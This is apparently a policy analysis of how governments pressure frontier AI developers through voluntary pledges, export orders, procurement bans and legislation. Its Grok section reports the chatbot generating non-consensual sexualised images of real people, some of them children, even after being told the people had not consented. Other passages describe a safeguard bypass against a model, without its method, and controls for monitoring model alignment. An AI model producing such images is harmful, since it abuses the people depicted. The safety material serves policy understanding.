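| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment; prevent them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
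| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the controls, receive reports from the team and the auditors, and make sure problems are fixed | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

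The layers are sensible in principle. If a company's engineers miss a fault in their own controls and the internal team is reluctant to report it, an auditor can still take it directly to the board. But each step depends on details that the Accord leaves out. Business Standard points out that it doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method. The Accord also doesn't require companies to publish audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. Critics quoted in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* add that the text doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls", or specify how to measure them.

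*Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) argues that, as a result, companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Of two developers with external auditors, one might give its auditor full access to unreleased models for three months, while the other asks for a two-week review of its paperwork.

In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) judges the Accord by the committee's legal test for its binding security agreements with companies, which must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The former official notes that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and that a government lawyer would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement. The companies use "will"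 only when promising to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The former official also considers the Accord less detailed than the 2023 commitments.

The December milestones partly answer this criticism. Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by a given date, at least if the company names the auditor. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), wrote that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". But most of the deadlines are for preparatory steps. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is no date for finishing an audit and no penalty for missing a deadline. A company could meet all of the milestones without any outside testing of its controls.

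### A first step towards law, or a substitute for it

The Accord allows both readings. It says that it may make sense to codify the measures "over time", but does not specify when this would happen or who would decide.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, favoured the first reading. "It is that this is a start," he told reporters, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The history of safety frameworks supports him, since they began as company policies, became an international pledge in Seoul and are now compulsory in California. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that a bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, already contains many of the Accord's principles.

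A pledge can also weaken opposition to a law. If $90 million of the $300 million cost in the example is for things a developer already does under its pledge, the law adds only $210 million to its costs, and the developer has less reason to fight it. It may even want the law, so that competitors have to spend the money too.

Yet the same $90 million reduces what legislators would gain from passing the law. A busy Congress could reasonably decide that the companies have the matter under control. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, quoted in Nautilus, read the Accord as meaning, in effect, "We agree not to be regulated." Duball calls it a stopgap and notes that Trump still opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, at the launch, the vice president praised the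 administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

At the federal level, the evidence so far favours the second reading. The administration weakened its June order before issuing it, and a president who publicly opposes a law lowers q, which reduces how much voluntary effort companies have reason to offer. Three states, however, have passed frontier AI laws, so the Accord has not relieved the companies of all regulation, if that was its aim. Crowell & Moring also describes new California legislation on validating AI auditors.

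Some signatories may want a law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written two weeks earlier that the most effective approach would be to regulate every American frontier developer, with compulsory transparency and outside audits. A company that plans to do these things anyway could gain more than it loses from a law that also binds its rivals. Segerson and Miceli's model can't explain why such a company would volunteer, because the company has no law to fear. Its signature is therefore weaker evidence that the threat worked than that of a company that had lobbied against regulation.

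The task force adopted its charter in October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The next evidence may come from its report on the risks and opportunities of AI, due around the beginning of February 2027, just after the January deadlines. A recommendation to make audits compulsory would support the first reading.

### Could the FTC punish a broken pledge?

The Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", isn't legally binding, but a voluntary promise can have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material, meaning likely to affect their choices.

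The FTC has used this power to enforce voluntary schemes before. From 2000 to 2020, American companies could join one by declaring that they followed privacy principles negotiated with the European Union. The FTC brought cases against companies that falsely claimed to be members. Most of these companies had never joined or had let their membership lapse, which is much easier to prove than a failure to follow the principles.

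A similar case would be straightforward against an AI company that falsely told customers an independent auditor had approved its controls. But if a company sincerely planned to hire an auditor by 31 December and didn't hire one until March, the FTC would struggle to show that it had deceived anyone. The case would be even harder to make if the company had only promised to "aim" for that date.

The words "believe" and "should" in the Accord protect the companies in the same way, although Mascellino reports that the companies also committed to the measures whether or not these became law. The FTC would then have to show that the promise mattered to consumers. This may be easier to show for a bank buying an AI system to handle its accounts than for someone using a free chatbot.

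Even if the FTC wins a case, it generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It obtains an order, and the company faces penalties if it violates that order. Facebook, for example, accepted an FTC order over its privacy promises in 2012 and in 2019 paid $5 billion for violating it. A penalty that takes seven years does little to prevent a risky release next month, though the prospect of many years under an order may deter a company that cares about its reputation.

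It is also unclear whether the FTC would want to act. Duball observes that Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the four officials leading the task force, so he will know exactly what the companies promised. But to enforce those promises, he would have to sue the administration's own partners.

Enforcing pledges in this way also discourages companies from making specific ones, because it is easier to prove that a company broke a specific promise than a vague one. A careful lawyer will therefore advise a company to promise as little as possible. The FTC can use the deception rule to enforce the promises companies make, but not to make them promise more.

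### Why pledges to slow down have led to lawsuits

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow development so that safety measures could catch up. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also called xAI) and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would reduce the value of paid subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

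American antitrust law treats a joint decision differently from an individual one. The plaintiffs accept that a developer may delay a model for as long as it likes, but they object to rivals agreeing on a delay, because customers then can't switch to a company that moves faster.

Unfortunately, reducing competition is also what makes a joint pledge useful for safety. A developer that slows down alone may lose customers to the others. A statement that senior staff at several labs signed in July described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", which an agreement would relieve.

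Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In a 1978 case, a society of professional engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, since Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The AI plaintiffs make much the same argument as the Court, writing that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

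The plaintiffs' difficulty is proving that there was an agreement. Executives who publicly praise the same essay may only share an opinion, and courts have held that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough without evidence that they coordinated it. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the companies slowed down and that subscribers lost something as a result. The case has not reached these questions. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported in November that the judge had refused SpaceXAI's request to be separated from the other defendants.

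The Accord avoids the greatest antitrust risk because it doesn't mention the pace of development. The lawsuit, filed eleven days before the signing, may have encouraged this omission, but Trump's opposition to any slowdown would explain it equally well. Each company's promise to hire its own auditor hardly restricts competition. The companies' promise to meet regularly and set standards is the firmest in the Accord and the most likely to get them sued. Crowell & Moring warns that it may raise antitrust concerns. Joint safety standards are often lawful when they are open and leave companies free to compete, but a standard that no model could pass for six months would look a lot like an agreement to delay.

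Amodei anticipated the antitrust problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. A president's signature on a voluntary accord doesn't by itself stop private plaintiffs from suing. Congress could pass an exemption. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has formally approved for national defence.

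The companies can also ask for a law. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs don't object to this, and American courts generally protect competitors who lobby the government together. The four companies can therefore jointly urge Congress to slow them all down, but they risk a lawsuit if they agree among themselves to slow down.

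## Restricting market access: export orders, contracts and product bans

The threat of a law is weak when companies can see that Congress is unlikely to pass one. A government can apply more immediate pressure by withholding permission to serve customers, a public contract or access to the whole country until a developer changes its conduct. Unlike a fine for a past violation, these losses continue until the government relents.

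A developer is most likely to give in if the threat is credible, the demand is clear and it expects relief once it complies. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat needs a matching assurance, because someone who expects punishment either way has no reason to obey.

Suppose a developer would lose L if the government shut it out of a market. It thinks the probability of this is p if it refuses the government's demand and r if it tries to comply. It should comply if doing so costs less than (p − r) × L. If L is $1 billion, p is 60 percent and r is zero, the developer will spend up to $600 million. If the demand is so vague that the developer has only an even chance of guessing what the government wants, r rises to 30 percent and the most it will spend falls to $300 million. If the government will punish it whatever it does, p equals r and it won't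 spend anything.

A ban may also harm the government, because a defence ministry that bans its supplier loses a model it relies on. The threat of a ban is therefore more credible if the ministry can buy a good substitute.

### The Claude Fable 5 order

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for cyber defence.

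Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required the company to cut off both models for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff.

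Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export. The US government had long restricted sales of AI chips abroad, but Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the directive as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone worldwide. This cut off Americans too, although the order was about foreigners. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

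The government first eased the controls on 26 June, when it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the group included over 100 organisations, federal agencies among them. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

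The shutdown lasted about 18 days. The developer in the earlier example, whose new model earned $500 million a month in extra profit, would have lost about $300 million in that time.

### What each side obtained

The government obtained a technical fix and some promises. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests and blocks them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

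Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed Anthropic's promises when he withdrew the controls. According to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own list is more specific. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, the company promised designated officials expanded pre-release access to the models and their safeguards. It also promised staff to work alongside government testers, computing power for government research, and quick warnings about significant bypasses.

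In return, Anthropic regained access to its market. It paid no fine, and its safeguards were stricter than before but of the same kind. Bove describes the outcome as a return to the situation before the government intervened, apart from the closer cooperation.

Anthropic had been working with federal testers for nearly two years, and it might have fixed Amazon's bypass without the order, perhaps without taking the model offline. The order probably sped up the fix and led the company to promise more than it otherwise would have. But the promises have no published penalties, so if Anthropic neglected them, the government's main remedy would be to threaten another shutdown.

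The seriousness of the bypass is still disputed. Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that, according to the government, the bypass gave Fable the capabilities of Mythos. Anthropic says the bypass allowed only routine defensive work. In the company's tests, several weaker models found the same software flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. If so, the order did little to stop attackers, who could have used another model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. The claim that government researchers found its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong also comes from the company, though the researchers' judgement could be correct even if Amazon had found a real gap.

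Accounts also differ on whether Anthropic prompted the order by refusing to act. Politico, as cited by Bove, reported that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. In its statement on the night of the order, Anthropic mentioned no such request. It complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence. Both accounts could be true, but neither establishes that the government first asked Anthropic to repair the model, which is different from asking it to withdraw the model. If Anthropic refused a request for repair, the order was an escalation after a failed negotiation, but if the government never made one, it imposed a very large loss before saying what would prevent it.

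### GPT-5.6 and the June executive order

Ten days before the Fable order, Trump signed an executive order on testing new models that seemed to rule out this kind of control. The White House had prepared a nearly identical draft in May but abruptly postponed it, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Some in the industry had wanted to limit the government's early access to 14 days rather than the 30 in the final order, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

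The text, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary process:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
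4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

The 30 days therefore run up to the release to trusted partners, and the public may have to wait longer.

Under another clause of the order, this process does not authorise mandatory licensing of new AI models. An agency can still require a licence under another law, and the Commerce Department did that ten days later. In his letter ending the Fable controls, Lutnick confirmed that Anthropic no longer needed special licences to export the two models. A developer reading only the executive order would have concluded that it could release a model without permission.

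The government treated OpenAI more gently. In June, the White House asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners, and OpenAI delayed the full launch. It said the process shouldn't become "the long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

OpenAI released the model widely in July after more negotiations. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that Altman then called the process "very productive", while the White House denied having approved or disapproved the release. If the denial is accurate, OpenAI waited for permission that nobody officially had the power to give. It had good reason to wait, because the government had just shut down its main rival's best model.

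The government had been testing some models before release since 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with what is now the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *US relationship with frontier AI developers takes the spotlight* (Whitford, 2026) reported in May that the administration was expanding these voluntary assessments while using federal contracts to influence developers. The June order was supposed to replace individual arrangements with a common framework by 1 August, but Axios reported in July that officials and companies were still working on it. Until developers have a framework they can rely on, they have to infer what the government will tolerate from the Fable and GPT-5.6 cases.

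### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

A government can also threaten to stop buying from a developer, as any customer can. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

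The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with any agency or anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. He warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

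Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military.

The demand was clear and the threat was credible, but Anthropic still refused. Under the earlier formula, it had too much to lose by complying. Anthropic argued that removing the limits would erode the purpose its founders had created it for, and it may also have feared losing staff and customers who cared about the limits. The $200 million contract was small for a company that investors would value at $965 billion in May. The ban on contractors was a bigger threat, and Anthropic told the courts that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

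Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two statutes. On 27 August, the federal district court in California set aside the designation under one of them. That statute covers only the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The judge found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She noted that Hegseth had considered declaring Claude essential to national security days before he declared it a threat, and that the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic afterwards. She also accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes.

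On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute, 2–1. That law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. As the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains, the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, even if the motive is good. It also found that the Pentagon acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's opinions. The dissenting judge warned that this reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions the government dislikes.

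The difference in wording explains how the designation could fail under one statute and survive under the other, but not why the two courts reached opposite conclusions about the motive for the ban. The appeals court stressed that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years, while the California judge gave more weight to what officials said when they acted.

Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a military can't depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful operations. This is the best argument for the Pentagon and a good reason to buy from another supplier, but it is a weaker reason to order contractors to stop using Anthropic for civilian work.

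The appeals court's ruling allows the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. It does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request, Foretek (2026) reported on 18 November in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has overturned three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

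### When a request becomes a threat

The designation was at least a formal decision that Anthropic could challenge. Officials can also get results just by asking, as they did with GPT-5.6, though two Supreme Court cases limit how far they can go.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission had no power to ban books or prosecute anyone, but it thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation, reminded them that it could recommend prosecution, and sent the lists to the police. Officers visited distributors to ask what they had done in response. The Supreme Court held that this was censorship in practice and therefore unconstitutional, although distributors were formally free to ignore the lists.

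*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) involved New York's Department of Financial Services, which will also house the state's new AI office. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group, alleged that the department's head had offered to overlook insurers' unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with the NRA. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not use their regulatory power to coerce others into punishing it for its views. To tell persuasion from coercion, courts look at the official's wording and tone, whether the official has power over the listener, whether the listener perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

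Hegseth's ban on contractors resembles the *Vullo* case, because he used his power over one group of companies to isolate another. The GPT-5.6 request was more like the letters in *Bantam Books*. OpenAI could argue that any sensible company would have taken the request as a threat because Anthropic's models were offline at the time.

OpenAI would probably still lose if it sued. Both precedents protect speech from officials who object to its content, but the White House was worried about what GPT-5.6 could do to computer systems. Courts also haven't settled whether releasing a model counts as speech. OpenAI had little reason to sue over a delay of a few weeks when a lawsuit could take years. The NRA won in the Supreme Court six years after the events, and in 2025 a lower court still granted the official immunity from damages.

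A developer that receives a formal export order may have even less protection. The main export control statute exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from most ordinary rules on judicial review, though a company can still raise constitutional claims.

### Grok and the countries that blocked it

Governments outside the United States can also deny a developer access to their markets. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or less clothing. Most of the victims were women, but some were children, and Grok posted many of the results publicly.

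On 9 January, xAI limited image generation through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers. This made users easier to identify but otherwise mostly meant that abusers had to pay. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day and Malaysia the day after. On 12 January, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation of X under a law that allows fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue and, in serious cases, court orders to block a service. Two days later, California's attorney general also opened an investigation, and X announced tighter limits.

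| Limit | Where in the product | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Only paying subscribers can create or edit images | Grok's account on X | All |
| Nobody can edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing | Grok's account on X | All |
| Nobody can generate images of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing | Grok's account and the Grok feature inside X | Only those where such images are illegal |

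Malaysia restored access on 23 January, and Indonesia restored it conditionally on 1 February. The pressure had led xAI to go from charging for the feature to restricting it within a week. The blocks, investigations and public anger came at the same time, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

The limits also had gaps. Journalists found that Grok's separate app and website still produced such images. In early February, Reuters reported that Grok's public account had largely stopped posting them, but that the chatbot still sometimes made them in private, even when reporters told it that the people in the photographs hadn't consented.

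Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, but xAI could sort its own roughly by location, so it was able to apply one of its limits only where the law required it. Such selective compliance gives a government part of what it wants without changing the product elsewhere. Here it protects people poorly, because a user in a country without such a law can still make an image of a woman in London, and a user in London can disguise their location.

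### Speed without rules

Speed is the main argument for restricting market access, because a new model can become dangerous before legislators have agreed on how to define it. The government acted against Fable three days after its release, and Anthropic had a fix within three weeks. By comparison, California took almost nine months to pass SB 53 and another three to bring it into force.

Restricting market access also gives governments more leverage than the fines in most AI laws, and other developers notice. Altman told CNBC that companies need to be confident in their safety claims, because "otherwise the world is going to get uncomfortable very fast". A single order can therefore make several developers more careful, although it binds only one.

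But nobody outside the government can predict when it will use this power. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe models through a legal process that is transparent and based on technical facts. It argued that the Fable order met neither condition, and warned that blocking every model with a narrow bypass would halt new releases across the industry, since no developer can prevent every such bypass.

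The same discretion makes it hard to detect when these powers are used politically. The administration that shut down Fable had been fighting Anthropic in court for three months and had called it a "radical left, woke company". It sent Anthropic an order but OpenAI only a request. The difference might reflect a grudge, but Fable was already on sale, so the government could no longer delay its launch as it could with GPT-5.6. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic was treated fairly, and a developer may reasonably conclude that it is safer staying on good terms with the president. Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, reports Anthropic's argument that the September ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

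Harsh orders may also discourage people from looking for problems. Amazon's researchers found a flaw, and their report led to the shutdown of a product in which Amazon had a large stake. The next company in that position might tell only the developer, or test less thoroughly. But a rival would have an incentive to exaggerate any flaw it found.

An agreed standard for judging how serious a bypass is would help with some of this. According to a source quoted by Axios, such a standard might have made the export controls unnecessary. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on four questions:

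- How far does it take an attacker beyond what existing tools allow?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can someone find or obtain it?

On Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would have scored low on the first two, because it was narrow and because weaker models could do the same things. The government thought the bypass unlocked Mythos's capabilities and would have scored it much higher on the first. A common scale wouldn't have resolved that disagreement by itself, but with one, the two sides would have known which tests to run.

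The developers drafting the scale would also be judged by it, so they have reason to set the threshold for action high. A scale also doesn't oblige the government to act. For that, Congress would have to specify in law what score justifies a shutdown, how much notice the developer gets and who hears an appeal. Notice and appeals take time, so the law would also need to allow a short emergency order, perhaps of a week or two, when officials think waiting is too dangerous.

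## Veto players: who can block, delay or weaken a law

The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026, would create emergency orders of this kind. The commerce secretary could suspend a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. These orders would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on these grounds, which might have ruled out the export order against Claude Fable 5.

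By early December the House had not voted on the bill. To become law, it needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, or of two thirds of each chamber if the president vetoes it. The political scientist George Tsebelis calls such actors veto players, meaning people or groups whose agreement is needed to change policy. In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), he distinguished institutional veto players, such as presidents and legislative chambers, from partisan ones, which are political parties.

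A lobbyist, by contrast, can only persuade. In February 2026, the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a frontier AI bill by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. The president has no vote on Utah's laws, so the state's senators could have ignored the letter. In May, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it anyway.

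Constitutions are an imperfect guide to who the veto players are. The British monarch can in theory refuse to approve a law, but no monarch has done so since 1708.

### What can pass on a scale from 0 to 10

In a hypothetical example, AI policy is rated for strictness from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a ban on new frontier models). Existing policy is at 2, and the three veto players would ideally like 3, 6 and 8. Each accepts a change only if the new policy is at least as close to its ideal as the existing one. The player at 3 is one point away from existing policy, so it accepts anything from 2 to 4. The other two would accept anything from 2 to 10. Because all three must agree, only policies from 2 to 4 can pass, although two of the players want at least 6.

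If existing policy is at 5, no change can pass, because the player at 3 refuses anything stricter and the other two refuse anything weaker. The same holds for any existing policy from 3 to 8, since every change would move it further from at least one player's ideal.

A new state law can change the policy developers face without any federal veto player's agreement. If the largest states raise the policy from 2 to 5, the player at 3 would like Congress to cut it back but can't get the others to agree. A policy analyst quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) similarly said of federal attempts to override state laws that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets". But if the states overreach and raise the policy to 9, even the strictest player would prefer something slightly weaker, and a federal law between 7 and 9 can pass.

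An incident changes what the players want. If a serious AI accident moves the most reluctant player's preferred position from 3 to 5, that player will accept anything up to 8.

| Situation | Most reluctant player accepts | Player at 6 accepts | Player at 8 accepts | What can pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing policy at 2 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 10 | 2 to 10 | 2 to 4 |
| States raise it to 5 | 1 to 5 | 5 to 7 | 5 to 10 | Nothing new |
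| States raise it to 9 | 0 to 9 | 3 to 9 | 7 to 9 | 7 to 9 |
| Policy at 2, but an incident moves the player at 3 to 5 | 2 to 8 | 2 to 10 | 2 to 10 | 2 to 8 |

Whoever drafts the law chooses from the range that can pass. In the first row, it hardly matters who drafts, because the player at 3 would propose 3 and either of the others would propose 4. After the incident, the drafter could get anything from 5 to 8 passed, so the choice of drafter matters much more.

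Tsebelis, in *Veto Players* (2002), argues that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players or the distance between them grows. In this example, the distance matters more than the number. A fourth player at 5 would change nothing, because it would accept everything from 2 to 4, but a fourth player at 2.5 would cut the range of acceptable policies to between 2 and 3. A company without a veto could have the same effect by lobbying the player at 3 to move to 2.5.

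In practice, nobody can directly measure which policy a politician prefers. *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* (Ganghof 2003) describes the common assumption that people with a veto will use it against policies that harm their interests. This is plausible, but researchers can easily infer someone's interests from a vote and then use those interests to explain the same vote. The theory is more useful when researchers know a player's views before the vote.

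### Seventy approvals in a row

A policy that needs many approvals can fail even when nobody firmly opposes it. *Implementation* (1973), by Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky, counts 70 separate agreements that a federal job creation programme in Oakland, California, needed. If each agreement independently has a 99 percent chance of success, the chance that all 70 succeed is about 49 percent. That chance falls to about 3 percent if each has a 95 percent chance, and to about one in six million if each has an 80 percent chance.

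Many government programmes do get finished, however. Elinor Bowen's *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox* (1982) explains why. People who are refused can ask again. If each attempt has an 80 percent chance of success, the chance of failing three times at a given step is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. With three attempts allowed at every step, the chance of completing all 70 rises to about 57 percent. Officials can also bundle several approvals into one. If they combined the 70 steps into 10 packages, each still with an 80 percent chance per attempt, the chance of getting every package approved would be 11 percent with one attempt at each and 92 percent with three.

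Both calculations assume that each decision is independent of the others. A committee that had no time for a bill in May might well approve it in September, but a governor who thinks the bill is wrong will keep refusing it. To get past a player who objects to the bill itself, supporters have to change the bill, wait for an event that changes the player's mind, or replace the player.

Bundling also has drawbacks, as Obernolte and Trahan found with the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft they released in June 2026. It ranged from school lessons to safety rules for frontier developers, and as one bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. If each independently had an 80 percent chance of approving it, the chance that all eight would approve it was only 17 percent. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Obernolte and Trahan split the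 draft by subject so that each part could go to the relevant committee. The chance that every part survives would still be 17 percent, but teacher training grants no longer have to wait for an agreement on catastrophic risk.

Eleven of the bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and hoped to recombine the bills for a single floor vote in December.

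### What two governors did with their vetoes

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers who spent over $100 million training a model to be able to shut it down, hire outside auditors, and withhold the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, arguing that a law based on a model's size and cost could give the public false confidence, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The legislature could have overridden him with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but it hasn't overridden a governor in more than four decades.

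Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and Wiener drew on their report for SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Bowen's advice to try again worked, but only because Wiener asked for less. SB 53 doesn't require developers to hold back a dangerous model or hire an auditor. It gives them 15 days to report an incident, while SB 1047 would have given them 72 hours. Under SB 1047, the penalty for a first serious violation could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. That would be $50 million for a model that took $500 million of computing power to train, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

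SB 1047 was stricter than Newsom would accept, but SB 53 was within his limit. Wiener may have given up more than he needed to, since a governor who wants concessions has no reason to reveal that limit.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, got changes to the RAISE Act without vetoing it. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025. Under a common New York practice, the governor can agree to sign a bill if the legislature promises to amend it in its next session, and Hochul signed in December on those terms. The original bill barred developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have taken effect 90 days after she signed it. The amended law drops that ban, cuts the maximum penalties by 90 percent and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

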